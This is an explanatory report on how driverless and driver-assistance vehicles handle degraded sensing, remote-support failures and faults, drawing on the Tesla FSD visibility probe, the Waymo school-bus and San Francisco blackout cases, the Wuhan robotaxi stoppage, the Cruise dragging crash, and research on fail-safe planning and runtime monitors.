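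Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting a federal report on it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. The agency is concerned about both the original and the updated software. In March it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

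Tesla has also announced a change to how it processes camera data. According to NHTSA, the company said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If so, the change would address one of the conditions at issue, but not a dust cloud that blocks the view. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for test results and an assessment of whether the change would have helped in each crash.

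The engineering analysis was apparently still in progress when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it in October 2026. Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters when the agency opened the analysis in March. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due by 12 August, but it isn't clear whether the company met that deadline. Tesla may ask the agency to keep business information confidential, so outsiders may never see some of the most useful measurements.

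### Can the driver be responsible for what the cameras miss?

Tesla's general defence is that the driver is in charge. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the company has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. The report concerns a separate investigation into traffic violations, but the same argument would apply equally to poor visibility.

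Tesla took a similar position on Autopilot, its earlier driver-assistance system. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems prevent drivers from using them in conditions the systems were not designed for. Five manufacturers described steps they were taking. According to Sumwalt, Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to Level 2, because the driver decides where to use the system.

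This correctly describes a Level 2 driver's duties, but it doesn't show that drivers can carry them out. The NHTSA letter says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that poor visibility was impairing FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

Tesla's publicity makes the second kind of misunderstanding more likely. In the letter, Tesla is asked whether each of 15 public statements implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, he replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to a user who asked about texting while FSD was driving. It is unknown whether these posts influenced any of the nine drivers.

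A crash on 13 October 2026 may be an extreme case of a driver failing to take over. A Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, and nobody has established that poor visibility contributed. If the driver's account is true, a better warning about the cameras would have helped only if it woke him.

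An attentive driver can see fog or low sun, but can't see how much of the road is still visible to the cameras. The driver's eyes may adjust to glare that washes out a camera image, and FSD may have driven smoothly through similar glare the day before. Without an alert, the driver has to infer the fault from how the car behaves. If FSD has missed a stopped vehicle, the first sign may be that the car does not slow down, and by then much of the stopping distance may be gone.

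## What if remote support or the network fails?

When a driverless taxi's software can't interpret a scene, the vehicle sends a question over the mobile network to a person in an office. This backup can fail if the connection is slow or lost, the person makes a mistake, or too many vehicles need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a surge of these questions, and some of Waymo's cars blocked traffic while they waited for replies. In March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, a Chinese internet company, stopped in traffic in Wuhan on the same evening. The police described the cause only as a "system malfunction".

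### How a request for help works

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in the US, limits its remote staff to remote assistance, meaning they advise a truck while it drives itself. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies, including Aurora, about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff supply human judgment on matters such as an unusual road closure, and that the truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

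According to Waymo's reply to the senator, a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request, and software assigns it to a free agent who is certified for that kind of question. When the agent answers, the car checks the answer against current conditions and can reject it. The exchange takes seconds, and the car remains in control throughout. Waymo also wrote that the car settles the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers.

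About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is possible because nobody watches any car continuously. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines.

These figures show little about how much help the cars need. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, the agents could handle up to one request for every 2.8 miles driven. The actual request rate could be anywhere below that, and all seven companies declined to disclose it.

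### Delay and lost connections

Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. In remote driving, the delay counts twice, once for the video and once for the brake command. At 20 m/s, a car would therefore travel 6 m with the shorter delay and 10 m with the longer one, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts. At 10 mph, the delays would add 1.3 m and 2.2 m. Since these are medians, half of all transmissions take longer.

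*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a summary of the companies' answers by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Markey's staff found no research or federal standard that sets a maximum delay for remote assistance. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, reported a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, information takes 300 milliseconds to reach the agent and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

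Network delay is only a small part of the wait for remote assistance. Using an agent in the Philippines instead of Arizona adds about 0.2 seconds to an exchange that lasts several seconds. A bigger problem is that the scene can change while the agent is thinking. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route around an obstacle, but the car detected a bicyclist about to enter that route and waited until the road was clear.

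If the connection drops during remote assistance, the car's own software is still driving. Waymo wrote that its cars can continue driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Aurora and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, described similar behaviour, while a Motional car stops in a safe position, moving to one first if necessary.

If the connection drops during remote driving, the car has no driver until it detects the loss and brakes. A car that takes half a second to detect the loss and then brakes at 7 m/s² would stop within 3.7 m from 10 mph but would need 39 m from 45 mph, with nobody steering. Tesla, which permits remote driving, told Markey that its cars verify the quality of the connection before they accept commands. It did not explain what a car does if the connection fails halfway through a manoeuvre.

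### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin, Texas. Students were boarding, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and none crashed. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

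Waymo had recalled its cars the month before this incident to update their software, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). In this incident, the car first responded correctly, but the backup reversed that response.

Every company assured Markey's staff that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and the staff use this case to dispute that. Their objection is persuasive for questions of this type. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But this car requested help because its software had not determined whether the signals were active, so it had little to check the answer against. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus, which would double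 the staff time for those questions.

It seems unlikely that the agent had no US driving licence or saw an outdated image because of a slow connection, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also raises these possibilities. The agent was in Michigan, and the agents with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The bus was already displaying its signals when the car stopped, so an image a fraction of a second old would have shown them too.

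### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a stranded car without waiting for staff or emergency workers to reach it. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

Several of these rescues have ended in collisions. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took control, drove up the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury, according to Electrek. In January 2026, another operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a collision in May, when a car hit a tree stump at 2 mph while an operator was helping it out of a dead-end road in Houston.

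The count had reached five by late November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. In more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, Motorhead found no description of a remote person driving.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate from these crashes, because the company doesn't disclose how often its operators drive. A successful rescue produces no crash report, which is why, as Electrek notes, every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision. The speed limit has probably kept the consequences small, but it doesn't give the operator a better view. Tesla called the stump in the Houston crash "hidden", and network delay is an unlikely explanation because a car at 2 mph moves less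 than half a metre in half a second.

Waymo states that it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that would let a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a traffic lane onto the shoulder of a fast road. This is close to the line between advising a car and driving it, but Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

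### How a small surge becomes a long queue

A remote agent who answers quickly and correctly still can't help a car whose request is waiting behind hundreds of others. Consider an example in which only the staff size, 70 agents, is real. If each request takes 30 seconds, each agent handles two a minute and the whole staff handles 140. On an ordinary day, 100 requests arrive each minute and almost none have to wait. If an unusual event across a city raises that to 200, the queue grows by 60 requests every minute.

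| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 26 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |

If demand returns to 100 a minute after ten minutes, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute, so clearing it takes another 15 minutes.

The backlog would grow faster if the questions were harder and took longer to answer. At 45 seconds each, the staff could handle only 93 a minute, and the backlog would grow by 107 a minute. Late answers would also create more work if the scene had changed and the car had to send a new request. If that happened with a quarter of the answers, it would add 35 requests a minute. Some cars would resolve their own questions and withdraw them, which would slow the growth. New requests would also slow as more of the fleet stopped, because a waiting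 car meets no new junctions, but that would not solve the problem.

An operator can respond by adding staff, reducing the number of requests or taking cars off the road. Thirty more agents would be enough to handle 200 requests a minute, if they were trained and available within minutes. Zoox told Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis in service. Waymo can also move work between its four centres, which helps when one fails but adds no capacity when all four are busy.

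### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were without electricity at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car might also request confirmation of its choice from remote staff, a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests in a short period that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

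Waymo attributes the problem to excess demand, not a lost connection. The company has the data to know this, but it published no figures for the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of cars that got stuck. The 7,000 crossings show that the software could often handle a dark signal, but not how many crossings followed a human confirmation or how long the cars stood at the junction first.

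According to a commentary at Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one car could require moving another first. That is difficult if remote agents handle each car as a separate case. In the queue example, they might answer a request from a car at the back of the line before one from the car at the front.

When city officials urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed service a day later. It then began a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

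The software update should reduce the number of requests, which is probably a more reliable way to prevent a backlog than hiring staff for a rare event. But it also removes some human checks, so if the software mistakes a working signal that it can't see for a dark one, a person may no longer review the decision. Waymo has not published data on how often those checks had caught an error.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that an earthquake would have been a problem. It could damage the mobile network as well as the power supply, leaving some cars without a connection while the others competed for the same remote staff. In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argued for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure.

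### The Wuhan stoppage

At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, according to the police notice quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Some halted in fast lanes with their hazard lights on.

The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* describes one passenger whose screen showed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Other passengers were afraid to open the door because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours.

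The number of stopped cars is fairly well established. A traffic police officer said it was at least 100, in a video that Reuters cites in The Standard, and a later Chinese article estimates 80 to 100. Baidu operates hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so the failure apparently didn't stop all of them.

The cause is much less certain. The best-sourced explanation is the police's preliminary one, a "system malfunction", which could refer to the cars, Baidu's servers or the connection between them. Baidu did not immediately comment. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published 100 days after the event, states more specifically that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and were programmed to stop where they were when this happened. It names no source for this. Two days after the stoppage, Internet Info Agency (2026) had also called a communication failure the likely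 cause, citing unnamed experts.

Lost contact would explain why so many cars in different places stopped on the same evening, but a faulty software update or a mistaken server command could have had the same effect. Network failure is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause, and a safety argument shouldn't treat Wuhan as a proven case of it.

The same two Chinese outlets report rear-end collisions behind the stopped cars. Internet Info Agency reported them on 2 April, and the July article mentions several by drivers who couldn't avoid the robotaxis in time. Neither outlet identifies a particular collision or cites a source. The police reported no injuries, which doesn't rule out collisions that only damaged vehicles. The available reports don't confirm any, though collisions would be unsurprising on a fast road at night.

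Support for passengers failed too. Internet Info Agency reported that the app still showed trips as running normally and that customer service lines were unreachable for long periods. The lines may have failed as part of the original fault, or stranded passengers may have overwhelmed them.

### One service behind a whole fleet

Both cases show why an average can hide the risk of relying on a shared service. Suppose each of 3,000 cars loses remote support 1% of the time. If the losses are independent, about 30 cars, scattered over several cities, are without support at any moment, and field staff can attend to the ones that get stuck. If the service itself is down 1% of the time, all 3,000 cars lose support together for about 88 hours a year. The average is the same, but the stuck cars now block junctions and each other, and field staff can't reach nearly all of them.

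A single event can also make many cars request help at once. Suppose that each of the 3,000 cars sends one request every half-hour on average, which gives the 100 a minute in the queue example. If the cars send them independently, the number per minute varies with a standard deviation of about 10, so a staff that can handle 140 a minute would almost never fall behind by chance. But if a blackout led 500 cars in one city to each send a request every two and a half minutes, those cars alone would produce 200 a minute.

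Company records would give little warning of this. A company could have years of data showing that its agents nearly always respond within seconds, but all from days when the cars sent their requests independently. An outside audit may not test for it either. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance. Waymo's description of the audit mentions training, daily operations and whether the work met the definition of remote assistance, but no test of a city-wide surge.

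A blackout is a common-cause failure if it makes the scene harder for the driving software to handle and also makes remote staff harder to reach. Separate computers in each car don't protect against this, because every car relies on the same pool of staff. Extra support centres help only if they don't share the network, software or workload that caused the failure.

### Do the vehicles need remote help to stay safe?

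The operators say that their vehicles' safety does not depend on remote support. Aurora requires that a missing response not affect the truck's safety, and Interiano says the truck could, for example, pull safely off the freeway. Zoox told Markey that its vehicles can operate fully without a connection, including pulling over. Waymo stresses that its software, not its remote staff, must prevent collisions in real time.

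This reply is reasonable for collisions, since remote help would come too late even over a perfect connection. Markey's staff object that a vehicle that stops operating when it loses contact does depend on that contact. The vehicle does need contact to finish the trip, but losing it need not make the vehicle unsafe if it can leave the road by itself.

The events in San Francisco only partly support the reply. Waymo reported no collisions caused by the delays, and its cars crossed thousands of junctions where the traffic lights were out. But some cars didn't pull over while they waited for an answer. They blocked streets that emergency vehicles might have needed, which Waymo gave as one reason for removing its fleet. These cars had neither lost their connection nor detected a fault, so the rule for lost contact may never have applied. A safe design also needs a limit on how long a car may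 wait in a traffic lane before it does something else.

The Wuhan stoppage is harder to reconcile with the companies' reply to Markey, although Baidu was not one of those companies. If the cloud explanation is right, the cars needed the connection, since losing it made them stop in fast traffic when their own sensors and brakes might still have been working. A draft Chinese standard would require vehicles to use their onboard systems to handle a loss of communication. If the fault was in the driving software, the stoppage is weaker evidence that the cars depended on the network, but they still needed outside help to get off the road.

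The companies' assurance therefore depends on where the vehicle stops. A car that has reached a minimal risk condition at the kerb can wait there for hours. But a passenger whose car stopped in the middle lane of the Wuhan ring road had to choose between staying inside and stepping out into traffic.

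## What should the vehicle do once protection is degraded?

Stopping in a traffic lane is the most drastic response to degraded protection, and it can leave passengers in danger, as it did in Wuhan. Milder responses let the vehicle reach a safer place before stopping, but they need more of its equipment to be working.

| Response, from mildest to most severe | What must still work | Main danger that remains |
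|---|---|---|
| Continue under tighter limits | Everything that normal driving within those limits requires | A driving error at any time before the repair |
| Finish the trip, then go out of service | The same, for the rest of the trip | A driving error during the trip |
| Leave the road at the next exit | Lane changes, junctions and a way to find a parking place | A driving error in the next few minutes |
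| Stop on the shoulder | Brakes, steering and a view of any lanes the vehicle must cross | A driving error while crossing, then a collision with the parked vehicle |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane | A collision from behind |

The last response is a "Blind Safe Stop", which Zheng and colleagues describe. Researchers validated it in 2020 for a vehicle that has lost all external positioning in a power failure. It uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors, so it can't detect an obstacle in the vehicle's path.

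### The minimal risk condition

A stopping manoeuvre should leave the vehicle in a minimal risk condition, where it is stationary and less likely to crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be the lowest available, despite the name. A car stopped in a fast lane could therefore qualify.

Zheng and colleagues give a stricter, mathematical version. Let S be the set of safe states after the fault, and let M be the states within S that count as minimal risk. A fail-safe plan must have some finite time K such that

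x(t) is in S for every t from 0 to K, and

x(t) is in M for every t from K onwards.

The vehicle must remain safe throughout the manoeuvre, reach a destination in the set M within a limited time, and stay there. Engineers choose what M includes. If they include the middle lane of a motorway, the requirement becomes much easier to satisfy but protects the passengers less. The review finds that current designs rarely connect these formal sets to regulators' definitions of the minimal risk condition.

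The first line of the formula also depends on other drivers. Proofs that a safe stopping path always exists typically assume that they behave as modelled, for example by obeying traffic rules. If a driver behind is following too closely, stopping might cause a collision.

### Designs that stop and designs that keep driving

A fail-safe design brings the vehicle to a safe state after a fault, usually a stop. A fail-operational design keeps the vehicle driving despite the fault, often by switching to a second system.

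Fail-safe and fail-operational designs overlap more in a car than in a factory machine, which can often cut its own power. A car at 30 m/s that brakes gently at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 150 m to stop, and it has to steer the whole way. Even a fail-safe car therefore needs some brakes and steering that keep working after the fault. Zheng and colleagues cite Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which has redundant braking and steering to keep the car controllable if a component fails. Redundancy adds cost and weight, and the logic that switches between the duplicates can also fail.

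Many faults leave a component partly working. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) calls this a degradation and reserves "failure" for a component that no longer works at all. After a degradation, the vehicle may be able to continue, provided it can estimate what it can still do.

### Predicting how far a damaged car will stray

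Reuter and colleagues built such an estimator for MOBILE, a research vehicle with four wheels that can each steer, drive and brake independently. When one wheel loses some of its steering, the controller can partly compensate with the others. The estimator is a small neural network that predicts how far the car will stray sideways from its planned path, based on the planned manoeuvre, the shape of the road and the performance left at each wheel.

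The researchers simulated 33,300 runs, combining 222 stretches of a ring road in Braunschweig with 15 manoeuvres and 10 conditions, from sound to badly damaged. They trained a network to predict a range for the largest deviation in each run. They then adjusted the ranges using 4,000 runs held back from training, so that the largest deviation should fall inside the predicted range in about 90% of new runs. This holds even if the network predicts poorly, as long as the new runs resemble those 4,000.

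Predicted ranges that cover 90% of test runs on average can still be unreliable where accuracy matters most. With a single adjustment for all roads, the ranges covered 94.3% of test runs on straighter stretches but only 84.8% on sharper bends. Adjusting the ranges separately for the two groups changed coverage to 90.5% and 90.8%, respectively.

In the paper's example, the car meets an obstacle, such as a parked vehicle, in its lane at 50 km/h and can change lanes or stop. The car has about 0.75 m of free space on each side. The planner rejects a lane change if the predicted deviation exceeds that space or reaches the 0.675 m cut-off used in the training data. In the badly damaged condition, one rear wheel has 8% of its steering range left, and one front wheel can turn at only 2% of its normal rate.

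| Limit on sideways acceleration | Sound car: predicted limit (simulated result) | Badly damaged car: predicted limit (simulated result) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 0.23 m (0.19 m) | 0.45 m (0.26 m) |
| 3.5 m/s² | 0.28 m (0.23 m) | 0.49 m (0.32 m) |
| 4.0 m/s² | 0.30 m (0.25 m) | 0.56 m (0.35 m) |
| 4.5 m/s² | 0.32 m (0.27 m) | 0.87 m (at least 0.68 m) |

The damaged car may therefore change lanes at up to 4 m/s² but not at 4.5 m/s². If the planner rejects every option, the car stops in its lane.

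This method turns "the steering is damaged" into a limit that a planner can use. But about one run in ten can fall outside the predicted range, which is far too many to support a safety case. All the evidence comes from simulation, and an ordinary car with a single steering system would have fewer ways to compensate for damage. The method also needs another system to report what is wrong with each wheel, and does not predict whether the next lane is clear.

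### Limits on place and time

The speed limit for a degraded vehicle follows from its remaining braking ability and sensing range, as in the stopping-distance example. To obey limits on where and when it may drive, the vehicle has to look further ahead, because a command that is safe for the next few seconds can still commit it to a route it should not take.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a monitor for missions defined by checkpoints, a goal, restricted areas and a remaining fuel budget. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor simulates several steps ahead. It rejects the command if any predicted state is too close to a collision or the road edge, or if the mission could no longer succeed from that state. If it does, a fallback slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane.

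They tested each method in 108 simulated runs with faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint:

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs that entered a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor that checks only the present state of the mission | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Monitor that looks ahead at both | 73% | 59% | 15% |

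The third monitor detected many faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because it often intervened too late for the vehicle to recover. Looking ahead one step gave a success rate of 52%, and looking ahead four steps gave 72%. In a small pilot with a learned controller, the full monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75% over 36 runs.

The fallback activated in all 30 failed runs analysed with the full monitor, but it was not enough to prevent failure. The vehicle also broke a driving-safety condition in 24 of these runs, and dense traffic was a factor in 21.

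These experiments tested faulty commands with a working monitor, but the same check could still enforce limits on a vehicle with degraded protection. The restricted area might be every road with a speed limit above 50 km/h, and the budget might be the number of minutes the vehicle may drive without its usual monitor.

Engineers could derive the time limit for driving without a monitor from the risk they accept. Suppose they allow a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time the monitor fails, and the learned controller makes a hazardous error once every 100,000 hours. The vehicle may then drive for six minutes after the failure. If the controller errs ten times as often, the limit should be 36 seconds. Setting the limit therefore requires evidence of how often the learned controller errs on its own.

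### Stop now or drive to the exit?

Suppose a driverless car is in the fast lane of a motorway, two minutes from the next exit, when its monitor stops working. The car could drive to the exit without a monitor, cross to the shoulder, or stop where it is.

Suppose a car stopped in the fast lane until help arrives has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious collision, and a car stopped on the shoulder has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Stopping in the lane takes 10 seconds of driving, and reaching the shoulder takes 30. An undamaged controller makes one hazardous error every 100,000 hours. But the fault that disabled the monitor may also have damaged the controller. Suppose a damaged controller makes one hazardous error every hour.

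| Choice | Time spent driving | Risk if the controller is sound | Risk if the controller is damaged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the fast lane | 10 s | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 350 |
| Stop on the shoulder | 30 s | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 120 |
| Drive to the exit | 2 min | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30 |

Driving to the exit is about 300 times safer than stopping in the lane if the controller is sound, but more than ten times as dangerous as stopping if the controller is damaged. Between these two choices, the car should stop if there is more than about a 0.3% chance that the controller is damaged too.

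When the shoulder is also an option, the car should drive to the exit if that chance is below about 0.04%, use the shoulder if it is between 0.04% and 1.6%, and stop in the lane if it is higher. A blown fuse in the monitor's own power supply might justify driving to the exit, but a cracked lens on a camera that the monitor shares with the controller would not.

The safest choice therefore depends much more on the diagnosis than on the controller's normal error rate. Even if a sound controller made ten times as many errors, driving to the exit would still be safest. A fixed rule, such as always stopping or always continuing to the next exit, doesn't account for the diagnosis or the road. Stopping in the lane is far less dangerous on an empty street with a 25 mph limit. Stopping is also safer than the table shows if a separate, sound controller can carry it out.

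### The Cruise crash

In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, moved off too soon after a collision. The car and a human-driven Nissan had set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She got across the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

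| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses track of her, and after this detects her only intermittently |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, where immediate braking would still avoid her |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
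| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had designed the pull-over to reduce risk. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either pulled over or stayed put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact and pulled over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software had misidentified where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself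 was.

The manoeuvre broke the first condition of a fail-safe plan, that every state on the way must be safe, even though the side of the road may well have been a good place to stop. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that only checked for broken parts would have found nothing wrong. The left side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

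The degraded mode detected that the car was not moving as it should and slowed it down. This stopped the car from dragging the woman further, although the system had not detected that a person was involved. Without the degraded mode, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a vehicle should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over by then. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the design. That criticism was fair, and waiting in a fast lane can be dangerous, but on this street, where the limit was 25 mph, waiting several seconds would have caused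 very little danger or disruption.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driving systems and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the flaw could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At Waymo's four million miles a week, that rate would mean one such collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

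The timeline is based on two reports by consultants whom Cruise hired, and one report is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends treating them as the account most favourable to Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledges that one of the department's stated reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

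### Which faults are well studied?

Methods are most developed for faults that change how a vehicle moves, because engineers can describe these faults with equations. Zheng and colleagues cite a control barrier function that tolerates failed actuators. Its developers tested it on the lateral control system of a Boeing 747 with severe rudder failures. For cars, other researchers have computed safe stopping paths that account for the limited steering force left after power steering fails.

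The evidence for methods of handling lost sensors varies in strength. Researchers have used formal logic to verify that a supervisor switches to a safe-stop planner when satellite positioning fails. Other methods have only experimental support. One of these places imaginary obstacles wherever the sensors can no longer detect anything, then plans a path around them.

Methods are least developed for scenes that the software misinterprets even though all its parts are working, as in the Cruise crash. These methods have statistical or experimental support but generally no proof, because nobody can bound how wrong the interpretation might be. In one design from 2024, a fast test flags an unusual scene and a slower language model selects a response. The planner keeps several fallback paths open while the language model runs.

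Methods that react only to detected faults also have trouble with gradual or ambiguous ones, such as a sensor slowly drifting out of calibration. A system that switches between two modes may react late to these faults, or flip back and forth.

Contingency planning lets the vehicle act before the diagnosis is certain. The planner prepares a separate plan for each possible diagnosis, and all the plans share the same first stretch. The vehicle drives that stretch while it gathers evidence, and it must choose a plan before any of them becomes unsafe.

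Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 100 m from a stationary queue and has either sound brakes (6 m/s²) or weak ones (3 m/s²). Ignoring reaction time, it needs 33.3 m to stop in the first case and 66.7 m in the second. It can therefore hold its speed for 33.3 m, or about 1.7 seconds, while it tests the brakes lightly. If the test confirms that they are sound, it can continue normally. If the result is still unclear by then, it must brake as though they were weak. A car that treated its brakes as sound until it detected a fault might discover the weakness only 33.3 m from the queue, and would then hit the queue at about 14 m/s.

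According to the review, researchers mostly use this kind of planning for uncertainty about other road users, such as whether a driver will cut in. In an early exception, the planner prepared for a sudden loss of grip, which is similar to the brake example. Applying the approach to more faults would be worthwhile, but the number of continuations grows quickly when several faults might be present at once.

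### How can a vehicle know that it is degraded?

A component can report its own failure if the failure is simple, such as a loss of power. For subtler faults, the vehicle has to compare at least two sources of information and look for a disagreement.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes two monitors for learned perception and how the system should respond to the problems they detect. The first compares the objects that several perception networks detect within a zone around the car. The zone depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance, so differences over distant objects don't raise an alarm. If one network's output differs from the majority, the system ignores it. The second monitor estimates whether the scene resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the system is supposed to switch to a simpler program that finds objects in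 lidar data using fixed geometric rules. A remote control centre can step in when neither response is enough.

The researchers tested the monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they put a box in the road with a poster of a car on it. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not identify a vehicle. The car made an emergency stop when the box entered the zone. In the second, the car made an emergency stop for a person lying in the road, a posture missing from the training data. After they retrained the network on recordings of this encounter, it recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

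These demonstrations show that the monitors can work on a real car, but the paper gives no rates of missed or false alarms. It also did not test the switch to the simpler program, the step that would let the car keep driving. With only two networks there was no majority, so the monitor could detect that one was wrong but not which one. Once retraining had removed the alarm, stopping for the person depended on the ordinary driving software.

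The Cruise car's wheel-slip response relied instead on comparing the motion the software ordered with the motion that followed. This can reveal unanticipated faults because it doesn't require identifying the cause. But it works only once the vehicle is moving, and in San Francisco the first few feet of movement already caused harm.

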